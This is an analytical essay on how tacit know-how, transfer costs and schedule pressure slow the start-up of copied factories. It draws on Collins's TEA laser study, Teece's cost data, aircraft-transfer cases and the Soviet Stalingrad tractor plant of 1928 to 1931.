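# Copying foreign factories: how know-how limits the speed of catch-up production, and what that implies for AI-directed industry

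## What has to be moved when a factory is copied

Technology transfer means getting a process that works in one plant to work in another, run by other people. Countries that industrialised late have relied on it heavily, and so does any firm that opens a second plant. The receiver starts with a large advantage because somebody has already invented the method, shown that it works and found out roughly what it costs. Yet copied plants often start badly. The Stalingrad tractor plant, which American engineers designed for the Soviet Union, is a famous case, and firms that copy their own factories have milder forms of the same trouble. Anyone who forecasts output from a known design needs to know how long the trouble lasts, whether people run the plant or AI systems plan the work and instruct people or control machines (AI-directed production).

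A working copy needs a design, equipment, know-how and a supply of suitable inputs. The design consists of drawings, recipes and specifications, which can be sent abroad in an afternoon. Equipment takes months to order, ship and install, but money solves most of that problem, and the delivery dates are known. Inputs are easy to forget because other firms take care of them for the original plant. A steel mill, for example, holds its alloy within narrow limits, and a nearby toolmaker regrinds the dies. A copy that runs on coarser steel may break tools more often than the original ever did, and its managers may well blame the operators rather than the steel.

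Know-how is everything people must know and be able to do to run the process well, written down or not. A buyer can count crates and check drawings against an index, but there is no such list for know-how, so gaps in it mostly show up once the plant is running. The four also partly substitute for one another, which makes problems harder to diagnose. A skilled crew can get by with poor material and a worn machine, while a highly automatic machine takes less skill to operate and more to repair.

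### Know-how that is not on paper

The usual starting point is the observation by Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy, in *The Tacit Dimension* that "we can know more than we can tell". His stock example, which *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) sets out at more length, is the cyclist who keeps his balance but cannot say how, and may even hold a wrong theory of it. Polanyi's explanation is that a skilled person attends to the whole performance and relies on its particulars, such as small muscular movements or the feel of a tool, without attending to them. Shifting attention to the particulars spoils the performance, as when a batsman looks at the bat and misses the ball. Polanyi granted that motion studies can identify some of the movements and that this helps in training. But the learner still has to find the knack of putting them together, which the teacher cannot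 explain in words.

Polanyi meant this to cover factories too. He wrote in *Personal Knowledge* (1958) that even cloth and steel making involve "a measure of unspecifiable know-how" on which efficiency and quality depend (quoted in Beira 2026, *Michael Polanyi and Technology*). He was in a position to judge because he had done industrial research and co-owned several patents.

Tacit knowledge is the part of know-how that its holders have not written down or cannot write down. People learn it mainly through practice and contact with those who have it. Codified knowledge is what people have set down in drawings, manuals, specifications or software. Polanyi called the opposite of tacit knowledge "explicit", and he would have resisted a clean split between the two, because he held that a reader needs tacit understanding even to apply a written statement.

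"Have not, or cannot" covers several situations that need different remedies. Some know-how is unwritten because nobody bothered to record it, such as the setter's habit of letting the press warm up for twenty minutes. Someone who knows enough to ask good questions can easily record it by watching, asking and taking notes. Other know-how is secret. Better note-taking doesn't help here, because the holder controls what goes into the notes, so the receiver has to buy the secret, hire someone who knows it, or work it out from the product. Still other know-how, such as judging a melt by its look, is hard to put into words. Learners have to practice it beside someone who can already do it, and each expert can teach only a limited number of them.

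The sociologist of science Harry Collins has a finer classification. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, lists five kinds of knowledge that pass by personal contact:

- **Concealed knowledge:** the expert keeps back tricks of the trade, or a journal has no room for them.
- **Mismatched salience:** expert and learner watch different variables, so the expert does not realise what needs saying and the learner does not know what to ask.
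- **Ostensive knowledge:** pointing, demonstrating or feeling conveys it, and words or photographs do not.
- **Unrecognized knowledge:** the expert does something that matters without knowing that it matters. A visitor picks up the habit and neither of them notices.
- **Uncognized knowledge:** people do the thing without knowing how, as when they speak their own language grammatically.

Unrecognized knowledge is hard for a buyer of technology to obtain, because even an honest, well-paid and thorough seller can leave it out. To obtain it, the buyer can move people between the plants or copy everything, including details that look irrelevant.

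Collins sets aside the philosophical dispute over whether any knowledge is unsayable in principle, because new techniques always pass through a stage in which nobody fully understands them. He also describes how the tacit share of the knowledge shrinks over time, as contact makes unobvious things obvious, better science explains habits that people did not know they had, the skill spreads through a community, and somebody eventually packages the procedure in a "turnkey" device. If the same holds for industry, a mature process on standard machines should be much easier to copy than one developed last year.

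### Seven laboratories and one laser

The clearest demonstration is the spread of the TEA ("transversely excited atmospheric") laser, which Collins (1974) followed in *The TEA Set*. This is a carbon dioxide laser that runs at ordinary air pressure. At that pressure an electric discharge tends to collapse into an arc instead of spreading evenly through the gas. The TEA laser avoids this by discharging in very short pulses across the axis of the beam. A Canadian defence laboratory, which Collins calls Origin, had one working in early 1968 and announced it in early 1970, after two years of military classification. In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and he interviewed people at all of them.

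The laser makes a good test because it was fairly easy to build and it is easy to tell whether one works, since a working one lases. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000 and was mostly ordinary laboratory kit, and someone who had built the simpler version before could build another in a few days.

Nobody Collins spoke to had built the laser from written sources alone, even counting preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded learned the technique through visits, telephone calls or staff exchanges with a laboratory that already had it. Four of the twelve transfers he mapped involved someone moving for a longer period, for example on a fellowship or student placement. One visit was often not enough, and people who went home and failed would telephone or go back. Two respondents described failing to learn from a go-between who "had all the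 particulars" but had never built the laser.

Laboratories deliberately left some information out of their articles. A member of Origin told Collins that a published article always contains enough to show that you have done the work, but never enough for anyone else to repeat it. Visitors also met hosts who answered every question truthfully but volunteered nothing. The university laboratories feared competition from one another and hardly cooperated. Most British builders learned from one large government laboratory, which had little to fear from them as competitors.

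Secrecy is only part of the explanation, because the sources did not fully understand their own device. In one laser, success depended on the inductance of the transformer, which people in the field then considered an insignificant part. The man at Origin who spotted this was able to do so only because of his earlier experience. For the electrodes, one source laboratory supplied equations for the shape and gave the impression that the machining had to be very exact, which a British group found impossible. Another British group had filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, and an American group had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked well. Collins put the avoidable loss at perhaps six months and £2,000, as much as the most expensive set of equipment. The equations led the group to attempt more precision than the laser needed, and more documentation would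 probably have made that problem worse.

Collins did not say that building the laser from print was impossible, and two capable laboratories were at most six months behind Origin with the more advanced version. A later article gave scale drawings, tooling instructions and part numbers. An American group that planned to follow it still telephoned its authors first to check the tolerances, and changed the electrode material after the call. Collins also admitted that the field suited his thesis unusually well, because it was so new that scientists had not learned the relevant skills in their training. A factory may be harder to copy than a laser, because it contains hundreds of operations, any of which may depend on know-how that the documents omit. But the processes that people copy are usually older than this laser was, and a seller under contract has more reason to help than a rival physicist.

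### What the receiver already knows

The number of visits a laboratory needed depended partly on the expertise it already had. Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal (1990) generalised this point to firms in *Absorptive Capacity*. They define the term as a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside information, assimilate it and apply it commercially, and argue that it depends largely on prior related knowledge. Drawing on psychology, they explain that people store new facts by linking them to old ones. In one experiment they cite, students who already knew Pascal learned LISP much more effectively than students learning LISP as their first programming language.

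Firms build this capacity through research, staff training and manufacturing itself. Cohen and Levinthal doubt that a firm can simply buy it, because much of the necessary knowledge concerns the firm's own routines and new technical staff take considerable time to become useful. One brilliant "gatekeeper" who follows outside developments is not enough, because his colleagues need the background to understand what he tells them. In a fast-moving field, a firm that stops investing may never be able to re-enter it, which they call lockout.

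The theory predicts that production should ramp up faster the more the new process overlaps with what the receiver already does. The first plant in an unfamiliar industry should be slow to start and the second noticeably quicker, while long experience in textiles should do little for a chemical works. This stretches the theory somewhat, because Cohen and Levinthal tested it on firms' research spending, not on factory start-up times.

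Optimists about latecomers usually cite the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron. In *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective* (1962), he argued that industrialisation in backward countries, once it began, often differed considerably from earlier cases, including in the rate of industrial growth. A latecomer can borrow from a large backlog of techniques that the leaders had to develop one at a time.

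Abramovitz (1986), in *Catching Up, Forging Ahead, and Falling Behind*, explains why a follower country gains more than a leader when it replaces an old machine with the best available. The leader gains the progress made since it bought the old machine. The follower gains more than that because its machine was already out of date when it was bought. Suppose, for illustration, that best practice improves by 2 per cent a year. A leader that replaces a twenty-year-old machine gains about 49 per cent (1.02 to the power 20). A follower whose machine is the same age, but was already twenty years behind best practice when bought, gains about 121 per cent (1.02 to the power 40).

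The record supports the idea that countries starting behind grow faster, but much less reliably over short periods than over the long run. Across 16 countries from 1870 to 1979, Abramovitz found a rank correlation of −0.97 between initial productivity and later growth, so the countries that started further behind almost always grew faster. The correlation was only −0.32 for 1870 to 1890, and it was +0.48 for 1938 to 1950, when the more productive countries tended to grow faster. The sample also includes only countries that had industrialised by the end of the period, so it leaves out any that had the same backlog of technology to borrow from and failed to use it. Abramovitz says the potential for catch-up is strong when a country is "technologically backward but socially advanced", but he concedes that no one knows how to measure how socially advanced a country is.

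The two predictions conflict because a wide gap means more to gain from borrowing but usually less of the prior knowledge that makes borrowing quick. They also concern different things. Gerschenkron and Abramovitz wrote about national growth over decades, and a country can grow very fast even when every new plant runs a year late, if it starts enough of them. Neither theory predicts how many months a particular factory will take.

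### The channels

Technology reaches a new plant by a fairly short list of routes, and each tends to leave something behind.

| Channel | How it works | What is often missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Turnkey plant | A supplier designs, equips and hands over a factory ready to run | The ability to repair and alter the plant once the supplier's staff go home |
| Licence | The receiver pays for the right to use a design or process, often with documents and advice | Anything the contract does not name, and hands-on practice |
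| Hired engineers | People who have run the process come to work in the new plant | The experienced workforce they had around them before |
| Reverse engineering | The receiver takes a finished product apart to work out how to make it | The process: sequence, temperatures, tooling |
| Seizure | A state takes machines, papers or specialists by force | Willing teachers, spare parts and the old suppliers |
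| Study tour | The receiver's staff visit working plants and report back | Practice, and whatever the hosts chose not to show |
| A firm's own branch plant | A firm builds another plant and sends some of its own people | Local suppliers and a trained local workforce |

A licence is a good way to obtain secrets, but it does little to convey a feel for the work. Hired engineers bring that feel with them, though perhaps less of it than their employer hopes. In a review of Collins's later book on the subject, Taber (2013) reports that Collins sees the craft knowledge that limits transfer between laboratories as belonging to a community more than to any one person.

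Real transfers usually mix channels. The first Soviet five-year plan combined bought plants with hired engineers, and Nagyházi (2021) treats it as a hushed-up transfer of knowledge in *Egy elhallgatott tudástranszfer*. Transfers also happen outside heavy industry. The cases in *East-West Technology Transfer* (Jirásek and Becker, 1990) range from Fiat's long-range agreement with the Soviet car maker VAZ to McDonald's in Moscow.

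### Reading a production ramp

A production ramp is the climb in output from first units to full volume. Accounts of copied factories often give a single date for when the plant "opened", and that date hides most of what a forecaster needs. Four measures are worth keeping apart:

- **Construction time** runs from the start of building to a plant that is ready to operate.
- **First output** is the date of the first finished unit.
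- **Scrap rate** is the share of parts made that the plant must throw away.
- **Time to design capacity**, or start-up time, runs from first output to steady running near the rate that the planners intended.

Suppose two plants open on the same day, each designed to make 1,000 machines a month. Output rises steadily from zero to full capacity over 6 months at one plant and over 24 months at the other. Each plant averages half its capacity during this period, so the faster one makes 3,000 fewer machines than it would have at full capacity and the slower one makes 12,000 fewer, which is a year's planned output.

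Scrap losses multiply along a production line, so small losses at each step can produce a large total loss. Assuming that faults are independent and bad parts cannot be reworked, if a part goes through 20 operations and each spoils 2 per cent, about 67 per cent of parts survive. At 5 per cent per operation, only 36 per cent do. A crew that is slightly clumsy at every operation can therefore severely reduce a plant's output of good parts, even if no single operation has a high scrap rate.

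Together, these measures give a rough idea of what went wrong. Slow construction suggests trouble with money, builders or deliveries. A long wait between the end of construction and the first output suggests missing parts or installation errors. High scrap suggests weak know-how or bad inputs, and engineers can often tell which by running the original plant's material through the new machines. If scrap and output are both low, the likely causes are breakdowns and shortages.

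First output is the easiest of the four to stage, because a crew can assemble one unit by hand from imported parts in time for a ceremony. Time to design capacity needs a stated threshold, such as 90 per cent of the planned rate for three consecutive months, because one record month is weak evidence that a plant can sustain that rate. The planned rate may also be unrealistic. If the original plant never exceeded 85 per cent of its rated output, a copy that sustains 85 per cent has completed its ramp-up.

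## Estimating the cost and time of a transfer before it begins

Scrap rates and monthly output show how well a copied plant is running, but planners must set the budget and opening date before those figures exist. They therefore need to estimate the start-up time and the transfer cost in advance. The transfer cost is the cost of passing on and absorbing know-how, excluding buildings, machines and licence fees.

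Economic theorists mostly treated the cost of transfer as close to zero. Kenneth Arrow wrote in 1962 that the cost of transmitting a body of information "is frequently very low". *"Sticky Information" and the Locus of Problem Solving* (von Hippel, 1994) quotes this line as typical of the field. By 1969 Arrow was suggesting that the cost of communication is a fundamental influence on how technology spreads around the world. The economist David Teece took up that suggestion in his doctoral research and measured the cost in real projects.

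### What 26 projects cost

Teece (1977), in *Technology Transfer by Multinational Firms*, studied 26 projects that moved a manufacturing technology from plants in one country to plants in another. For each project, he added up the value of the resources both sides used to make the transfer succeed. This total differs from the price of the technology. A supplier may charge a high fee for a process that takes little effort to explain, or give a process to its own subsidiary for free and then spend heavily getting it to run.

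The measure covers the work of passing on and absorbing methods of organisation and operation, quality control and manufacturing procedures. It excludes knowledge built into machines or written in blueprints and specifications. For example, it would include the wages of an engineer who spends three months teaching a crew to run a press, but not the cost of the press or its drawings. Von Hippel reports that transfer costs, defined this way, averaged 19 per cent of total project cost and ranged from 2 to 59 per cent across projects.

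The range matters more to a forecaster than the average does. If a new project is similar enough to count as one more draw from the same pool, there is a 25 in 27 chance, or about 93 per cent, that its share will fall between the lowest and highest of the 26. So a forecaster who knows nothing else about the project can be fairly confident that its share will be between 2 and 59 per cent, which is too wide a range to budget with. The average is much nearer the bottom of that range than the top, so a few projects with high shares probably pulled it up, and the typical share may have been rather less than 19 per cent.

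A new project may differ from the ones Teece studied. He measured what firms spent on successful transfers, so his figures are little guide to projects abandoned halfway. The suppliers were multinationals that wanted the new plants to work, and von Hippel describes this group of studies as covering transfers "with full cooperation on both sides". *Technology Transfer by Multinational Firms* acknowledges that it depended on the participating firms' co-operation, and firms with an embarrassing project had an obvious reason to decline. All of this pushes the average down, so for a reluctant supplier, or a recipient working without one, 19 per cent looks more like a minimum than a midpoint.

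The age of the data is harder to allow for. The projects date from the mid-1970s or earlier, when asking the home plant a question meant sending a telex, making an expensive call or taking a flight. Communication is far cheaper now, and software handles more of the process. But many modern processes work to much finer tolerances, so more can go wrong. It isn't obvious which effect is larger, and the answer surely differs between a cement works and a battery plant.

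Several real costs also fall outside the measure. Eden, Levitas and Martinez (1997), in *The Production, Transfer and Spillover of Technology*, sort the costs that a technology's owner faces into four kinds:

- finding a partner, then negotiating, monitoring and enforcing a contract
- losses when one side tries to change the bargain in its own favour
- providing the technology, which is where they place Teece's costs
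- the risk that the knowledge leaks to competitors

They expect the first two to be lower within a firm than between firms, and the third to be lower too where the knowledge is tacit. A high cost of provision can benefit the owner because it also protects the process from imitators. An owner who benefits in this way has little reason to make the process easier to teach, unless it expects to teach it often.

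### What makes a transfer cheap or expensive

In Teece's account, costs vary because a transfer is cheaper when the supplier has already started up the same process elsewhere, the technology is older, more firms already use it, and the recipient has more manufacturing experience.

The supplier's earlier start-ups are probably the easiest of these for a planner to check. During a first transfer, the supplier's engineers learn which of their habits matter, which questions newcomers ask and which spare parts run out, and they bring this knowledge to the second. Eden and colleagues argue more generally that the cost of providing tacit knowledge depends on knowing the routines and falls with repeated trades.

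Older technology should be cheaper to move because its users have had time to learn its faults. Von Hippel cites the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg's example of a jet engine whose maintenance cost fell to 30 per cent of its initial level after a decade of use. A recipient who takes over the engine in year ten can in principle start at the lower cost.

But a count of years doesn't capture one drawback of age, which is that documents drift away from actual practice. Steenhuis and de Bruijn (2005), in *International Technology Transfer*, found this when they followed four transfers of aircraft production. When a Canadian firm moved a five-year-old cockpit line to Romania, the Romanian operators could not make certain parts. Skill was not the problem, because they had done about as well as Canadian operators on practical and theoretical tests at the start. A Romanian manager blamed the drawings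 and process sheets, and a Canadian manager agreed. Operators in Canada had been departing from the same faulty drawings for years, and their managers knowingly allowed this because correcting the paperwork cost money. The Romanian company could not do the same because it was legally liable for building exactly to the documents.

New technology caused the opposite problem. The drawings for an aircraft tail that had been in production for only a year kept changing as testing went on. The best process to copy is therefore one whose design has settled and whose owner has kept the documents up to date. A buyer can check both before signing, for example by comparing fifty randomly chosen drawings with what operators in the original plant actually do.

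Transferring a technology tends to be cheaper and faster when many firms already use it, partly because the recipient can hire people who have worked for any of them, buy standard machines and make suppliers compete for its orders. When only one firm uses the technology, all the experienced people have the same employer.

The recipient's experience matters because absorptive capacity depends on it. The economist Keith Pavitt, whom von Hippel quotes, said that even borrowers of technology need their own skills and must spend money on development and production engineering. A budget that includes only the supplier's invoices omits these costs.

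Twenty-six projects are too few to measure precisely how much each of these four influences contributes, because an old technology usually also has many users and a supplier with several start-ups behind it. The direction of each effect is believable, partly because the mechanisms are ordinary. But the study's percentage saving per start-up is not a reliable estimate for a semiconductor plant.

### A 500 million dollar plant

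Suppose a project has a total budget of 500 million dollars. At Teece's average, the transfer would take 95 million of that. At the low and high ends of his range, it would take 10 million and 295 million.

That calculation treats the 500 million as the whole cost of the project. Planners often start instead with a quotation for buildings and equipment, so they have to work out the total before applying the percentages. If everything except transfer costs 500 million, a 19 per cent share implies a total of 617 million (500 divided by 0.81), of which transfer takes 117 million. At 59 per cent, the total is about 1,220 million and transfer takes 720 million. Applying the percentages directly to the 500 million would underestimate the transfer cost by about 22 million for the easier transfer and 425 million for the harder one.

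The average also mixes first copies with later ones, so a planner who knows which copy is coming can make a more accurate estimate. The figures below use illustrative assumptions. Each plant costs 405 million dollars, excluding transfer. Transfer adds 150 million for the first copy, split equally between supplier and recipient. Each start-up that a side has been through cuts that side's cost for the next transfer by 30 per cent.

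| Plant | Transfer cost (million dollars) | Total cost (million dollars) | Transfer share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First copy | 150 | 555 | 27% |
| Third copy, run by a crew from the first two | 74 | 479 | 15% |
| Third copy, run by a new workforce | 112 | 517 | 22% |

With an experienced crew, the transfer cost halves by the third plant, but the total cost falls by only 14 per cent, because concrete and machines cost the same. With a new workforce, the saving is half as large. A country that puts its first three plants in three regions, each with local recruits, gets the smaller saving, because its supplier keeps learning but its workers start again each time. Moving the experienced crew helps the third plant but hurts the two that lose their best people, so the experienced-crew figure probably overstates the saving for the programme as a whole.

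The number of planned copies also determines how much to spend on making the process easier to teach. Von Hippel argues that the incentive to make information cheaper to transfer depends on how often it will be transferred. Suppose a programme of manuals, training films and practice rigs costs 20 million dollars and cuts the cost of each transfer by 10 million. It loses money on one copy, breaks even on two and gains 10 million on three. A supplier selling a single plant would sensibly skip it, so a buyer who hopes to build ten more would have to pay for it.

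### Paying for speed

Spending more can also shorten a transfer, up to a point. Teece (1977), in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs*, used data on twenty international projects, all setting up plants abroad with American technology, and estimated that costs rise as the schedule shortens.

The elasticity expresses how steep that trade-off is. It is the percentage by which cost rises when the schedule shortens by one per cent. If *C* is cost and *T* is time, then for small changes

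elasticity = (percentage rise in *C*) ÷ (percentage fall in *T*).

At an elasticity of 1, taking one per cent off the schedule adds one per cent to the cost. If the elasticity stays constant as the schedule shortens, cutting a project from *T*₀ to *T* multiplies its cost by (*T*₀/*T*) raised to the power of the elasticity. If the owner of a 500 million dollar project planned for 40 months wants it in 30, the cost rises to about 577 million at an elasticity of 0.5, 667 million at 1 and 889 million at 2.

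The same formula shows how far to shorten the schedule. Removing one more month costs roughly the elasticity times *C*/*T*. At the start, that is 12.5 million dollars for an elasticity of 1 and half as much for an elasticity of 0.5. If each month of earlier output is worth 10 million, shortening the schedule loses money at an elasticity of 1. At 0.5, the owner should keep shortening it until removing another month would also cost 10 million, which happens at about 29 months and a total cost of about 585 million. A government at war might value a month at 100 million, which would justify a much shorter schedule as long as the formula still holds at such speeds.

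Haste raises costs for several reasons. Managers who overlap tasks start some of them before the results of earlier ones are in, and then have to redo work. The new makers of the aircraft tail, for example, were tooling up from drawings that the designers were still changing. Extra people need supervision and get in each other's way. Managers in a hurry also skip tests that would have caught faults early.

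Teece found higher elasticities where nobody had yet used the technology commercially, in large projects, and in projects run by larger firms. The first finding fits the reasons above, because the builders of a first commercial plant have the most left to discover and so the most work to redo. He also notes that the factors affecting the elasticity resemble those affecting time-cost trade-offs in innovation, which makes sense if a first plant is still partly a development project. The result for larger firms is harder to explain. Perhaps they already ran tighter schedules and could cut little more time without much added cost, or perhaps changing a plan takes them more paperwork.

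This is bad news for a crash programme, because the plants it most needs early tend to be large and new. Hurrying the third copy should cost proportionally less than hurrying the first. One sensible response is to let the first plant proceed at its natural pace and rush only the later ones, although that works only if they can wait for the lessons from the first.

Besides coming from a small sample, the estimates depend on managers' judgement. Each plant is built only once, on one schedule, so managers have to estimate what other schedules would have cost. They can probably do this fairly well for a schedule two months shorter, but rather badly for one half as long. The 30-month figures above are already less reliable for this reason, and extrapolating to a plant built in a quarter of the usual time would be guesswork.

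The curve also concerns setting up the plant. A firm can meet a shortened construction deadline by cutting training and trial runs, then lose the months it saved because production ramps up more slowly. A researcher studying project schedules could count that as a success.

### Where the months go

The aircraft cases show delays in more detail than either set of averages. Steenhuis and de Bruijn held about 315 interviews with 45 employees, spent nine months in the field and compared each project's original schedule with what happened.

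| What moved | Route | Age of the technology | Drawings | Direct labour hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole aircraft | United Kingdom to Romania | 10 years | 96,000 | 368,000 |
| Cockpit | Canada to Romania | 5 years | 130 | 1,147 |
| Tail | United Kingdom to Romania | 1 year | 125 | 847 |
| Skin section | Germany to Netherlands | 7 years | 55 | 100 |

The size of the product alone accounts for much of the time a transfer takes. If one drawing in a hundred needs a query to the original maker, copying the cockpit takes one or two queries and copying the whole aircraft takes 960. A supplier's engineering office that answers ten a week would need almost two years to answer them all.

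The cockpit project shows that a first delivery can be on time even when the start-up goes poorly. The researchers classed a four-week delay, about a tenth of the installation phase, as high, which implies that the phase lasted roughly forty weeks. Three of its ten scheduled activities (factory layout, tooling, and small tools and supplies) finished more than four weeks late. The first cockpit still reached Canada on time because the Romanian firm added resources and shipped it quickly.

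Records can also suggest the wrong cause. In the whole-aircraft transfer, progress reports and letters suggested that production was late because the Romanian company lacked the transport to fetch parts from Britain. Interviews showed that the company had chosen not to send lorries because production was already late. It did not need the parts yet and would have had to pay for them on receipt. An analyst working from the documents would have recommended more lorries, which would have achieved nothing.

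Such trouble can also arise between experienced firms in two rich countries. The transfer of a skin section with only 55 drawings from Germany to the Netherlands did avoid some problems, such as the customs corruption that had held up the cockpit. But the two firms thought they were too expert to need training, which made the Dutch staff more likely to misread the German documents. The Dutch also organised production differently, so they had to rewrite the documents and get the German firm to accept the changes. Experience on the receiving side lowers the cost of a transfer, as Teece argued, but it can also lead firms to skip cheap training that would have prevented problems.

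Training causes some delays. Steenhuis and de Bruijn cite figures for a Ford plant in South Africa from Jack Behrman and Harvey Wallender's 1976 study of multinational firms. Ford sent more than 53 experts and hired around 150 local people a year for the first couple of years. Training a supervisor took 18 months, which Behrman and Wallender attributed to low levels of education. If a plant like that needs local supervisors to run a second shift, the shift cannot start in month six, even if all the machines have arrived. The owner can reduce the delay by starting the training before construction ends or by paying foreign supervisors to fill in.

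Finding faults takes more time. Von Hippel and Marcie Tyre studied 27 failures in machines that assemble circuit boards. Engineers drove two or three hours between the factory, where the machine was failing, and the laboratory that had designed it. The work moved between the two sites about twice per problem on average, and seven times in the worst case. No single piece of information was very expensive to send to the laboratory, but the engineers could not tell which pieces they needed until they had run tests at the factory.

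Distance makes that back-and-forth much slower. Suppose a new plant has fifty such problems, its engineers take them one at a time, and each problem requires two moves. If each move is a three-hour drive, travel adds 300 hours. If each takes two days by air, it adds 200 days. The actual delay should be much smaller, because real plants work on several faults at once and engineers can now send data and video for many of them. The delay comes mainly from faults that somebody has to see, hear or touch, and posting the supplier's engineers at the new plant removes most of it.

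The aircraft study does not provide a start-up curve, because only two of the four transfers reached continued production and the researchers described the causes of delay in far more detail than the climb in output. They found that recipients still needed help after proving that they could make the product, when the supplier no longer gave the project priority. A contract that ends the supplier's support at the first accepted unit is therefore too short. A buyer would do better to tie the last payments to several months of steady output, which keeps the supplier's engineers interested for as long as the plant needs them.

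## Buying whole factories and hiring foreign engineers: the Soviet Union, 1928 to 1933

Each aircraft transfer moved one product between firms that already made something similar. In 1928 the Soviet government set out to transfer foreign production methods to most of its heavy industry at once. Its First Five-Year Plan (1928 to 1932) called for hundreds of plants in industries where the country had few engineers and hardly any experienced workers. The state therefore bought designs, machines and supervision abroad, mainly from the United States and Germany. *The Effect of Western Technology on Soviet Industrial Development* (Markevich and Santavirta, 2025) estimates that the technical assistance from American firms alone was worth about 250 million dollars between 1928 and 1934, or 1.2 per cent of Soviet GDP in 1928.

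### How the purchase worked

For most of the 1920s, foreign firms could run plants in the Soviet Union under concessions. After 1928 the state closed down the concessions and paid foreign firms for help instead. Under a full technical assistance contract, a foreign firm supplied a process and a plant layout, sent engineers to supervise construction and start-up, trained operators, and let Soviet engineers work in its own plants. Foreign experts usually got a plant running with Soviet workers and engineers, then handed it over to Soviet managers, according to American Heritage's *How America Helped Build the Soviet Machine*.

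The United States did not recognise the Soviet government until 1933, so much of the Soviet Union's business with American firms went through Amtorg, a Soviet-owned trading company in New York that placed orders with manufacturers. The Soviet Union paid for this largely by exporting timber, oil and grain, but the Depression was shrinking the markets for them. The Depression also left many American firms and engineers short of work, which made them easier to hire.

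The most important contractor was Albert Kahn, the Detroit architect who had designed Ford's River Rouge plant. According to Crawford's *Soviet Planning Praxis*, his first contract, in May 1929, covered a single tractor factory at Stalingrad, and he kept the rights to the drawings, as American architects normally did. The expanded contract, which the government approved in draft that December, covered all industrial construction for two years and made the layouts, detailed drawings and specifications Soviet property, so the state could build from them as often as it liked. The records of Kahn's office list 531 completed factories based on its drawings and more than 4,000 Soviet technicians trained by its managers, but these figures don't measure how well the factories ran.

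Kahn also helped the Soviets find people. When they asked him for someone to put up the steel frame at Stalingrad, he recommended John Calder, who had done the same job for Ford at Dearborn. This account is from Carmody (2021), *An American Inspection Tour of the Soviet First Five Year Plan, 1931*, the posthumously published memoir of an American trade editor who toured the sites. Calder and his colleagues did far more than advise, and a Soviet industrial newspaper of July 1930 stressed that the American specialists at Stalingrad had superintended the whole construction (quoted in Sutton, 1971, *Western Technology and Soviet Economic Development 1930 to 1945*).

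Soviet negotiators often put penalty clauses in these contracts. One with the American firm E. B. Badger, for alcohol distilling units, set damages if the alcohol came out weaker than 99.8 per cent. Such a guarantee protects a buyer against bad equipment, but not against mistakes by its own staff. In 1937 the Soviets complained that Badger's units were performing poorly, and two engineers travelled from the United States to investigate. They found that the Soviet-built fermentation tanks had no agitator, so the liquid reaching the American equipment was uneven. The builders had left the agitator out even though Badger's drawings included one.

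Two of the largest projects went to firms from Cleveland. The Austin Company, which Henry Ford had recommended to a Soviet delegation, built the car plant at Nizhny Novgorod (later Gorky) along with a model town for its workers. Arthur G. McKee took on the steelworks at Magnitogorsk in the Urals, which Sutton calls a replica of the United States Steel plant at Gary, Indiana. Kahn found the scale of such projects hard to understand. He said an American owner would start smaller and leave room to expand, but the Russians told him, "We haven't time to learn to run, we must fly."

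### Stalingrad: eleven months to build

Stalingrad was the first of the big tractor plants. In 1927 the government approved a factory for 10,000 tractors a year, and a Soviet design institute drew up the plans without foreign help. At the end of 1928 the government raised the target to 40,000 a year, chose a 15/30 horsepower International Harvester model and sought American help. No American firm would design the whole plant, so several shared the work. Kahn designed the buildings for the three main shops, Frank Chase the foundry and R. Smith the forge, while other firms handled stamping, heat treatment and power. Soviet engineers worked on some of the designs in America. Sutton reports that the American design for the forge needed 7,200 square metres and 335 workers, compared with 12,600 square metres and 655 workers in the Soviet design. The Soviet institute had never run such a forge,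 so it probably could not have known how much space and labour its design wasted.

The builders first planned to start production at the end of 1931. In July 1929 the Politburo, the party's top committee, brought the start date forward by a year, and in November it raised the production target again, to 50,000 tractors. American engineers who saw the building plans said they could not guarantee the main shops on time. Managers at the state building organisation argued in print for a "reasonable" pace. The party treated opponents of speed as wreckers and removed the organisation's deputy director. It gave the construction to a new organisation, with Calder in charge.

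His crews finished the foundry in 191 days, compared with 375 in the American schedule, and the forge in 264 days, compared with 284. They built the whole plant in eleven months. The workforce on the site grew from about 1,200 in October 1928 to 17,700 in April 1930, and enthusiasm made up for some of the missing skill. The main shops needed at least 200 glaziers but the site had only 15, so brigades of young Communists installed the glass at around 20 degrees below zero.

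This worked because a novice glazier can see whether a pane fits and try again, and a badly fitted pane does little harm beyond letting in a draught. But a novice who sets up a milling machine badly may spoil every part it cuts until someone measures one. One official account later traced bad habits at the plant to the construction period, when people did most jobs by hand and the machinery was crude enough to survive rough treatment.

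Meanwhile the equipment was late. On 1 May 1930 the plant had about a quarter of what it needed. Some machines were three months overdue. The shipping information gave the weight in tonnes but didn't list the items, so nobody on site could plan the installation. The toolroom and repair shop had walls and roofs but little equipment.

The managers wanted tractors for a party congress that summer and ordered 25 of them, made by hand if necessary. John Becker, an American mechanic, described the result in the Soviet press, according to The Observer's *Factory Troubles in Russia*, reprinted in December 1930. Workers filed parts to shape in the toolroom day and night, ruined more than half the fine tools they were using and fitted unhardened crankshafts. The managers gave up after four tractors. Meanwhile, the foundry and forge stood idle for lack of the cutting tools and fixtures that the toolroom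 should have been making for the rest of the plant.

The plant formally opened in June 1930. It was supposed to make 2,000 tractors from July to September, but it made 41, and each broke down after about 70 hours of work.

### Twenty-two months to 144 a day

Most of the missing equipment arrived over the following winter. In December a government commission found that more than 90 per cent of the machinery for the main shops was in place, though the tool and repair shops were still short of equipment. Output remained poor, and an American who had worked at Ford for many years estimated that the assembly line moved for only about a third of working time. Some department was always holding it up because of bad castings, a broken machine or a lack of compressed air in the foundry, and the plant kept almost no spare parts, tools or dies.

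Stoppages multiply along a production line much as scrap losses do, so the line can stand still most of the time even if no single department performs terribly. A modest stock of finished parts would keep a stoppage in one department from halting the others, but a plant that is behind schedule tends to put every part straight into a tractor instead of building up a stock.

The plant's 3,000 machines broke down 6,000 times in eight months, an average of once every four months per machine. The rate was higher in the first quarter of 1931, with 3,230 breakdowns. Milling machines that had cost more than 27,000 dollars each failed partly because the workers had no rags to wipe off the oil. Four in five workers had less than a year of industrial experience.

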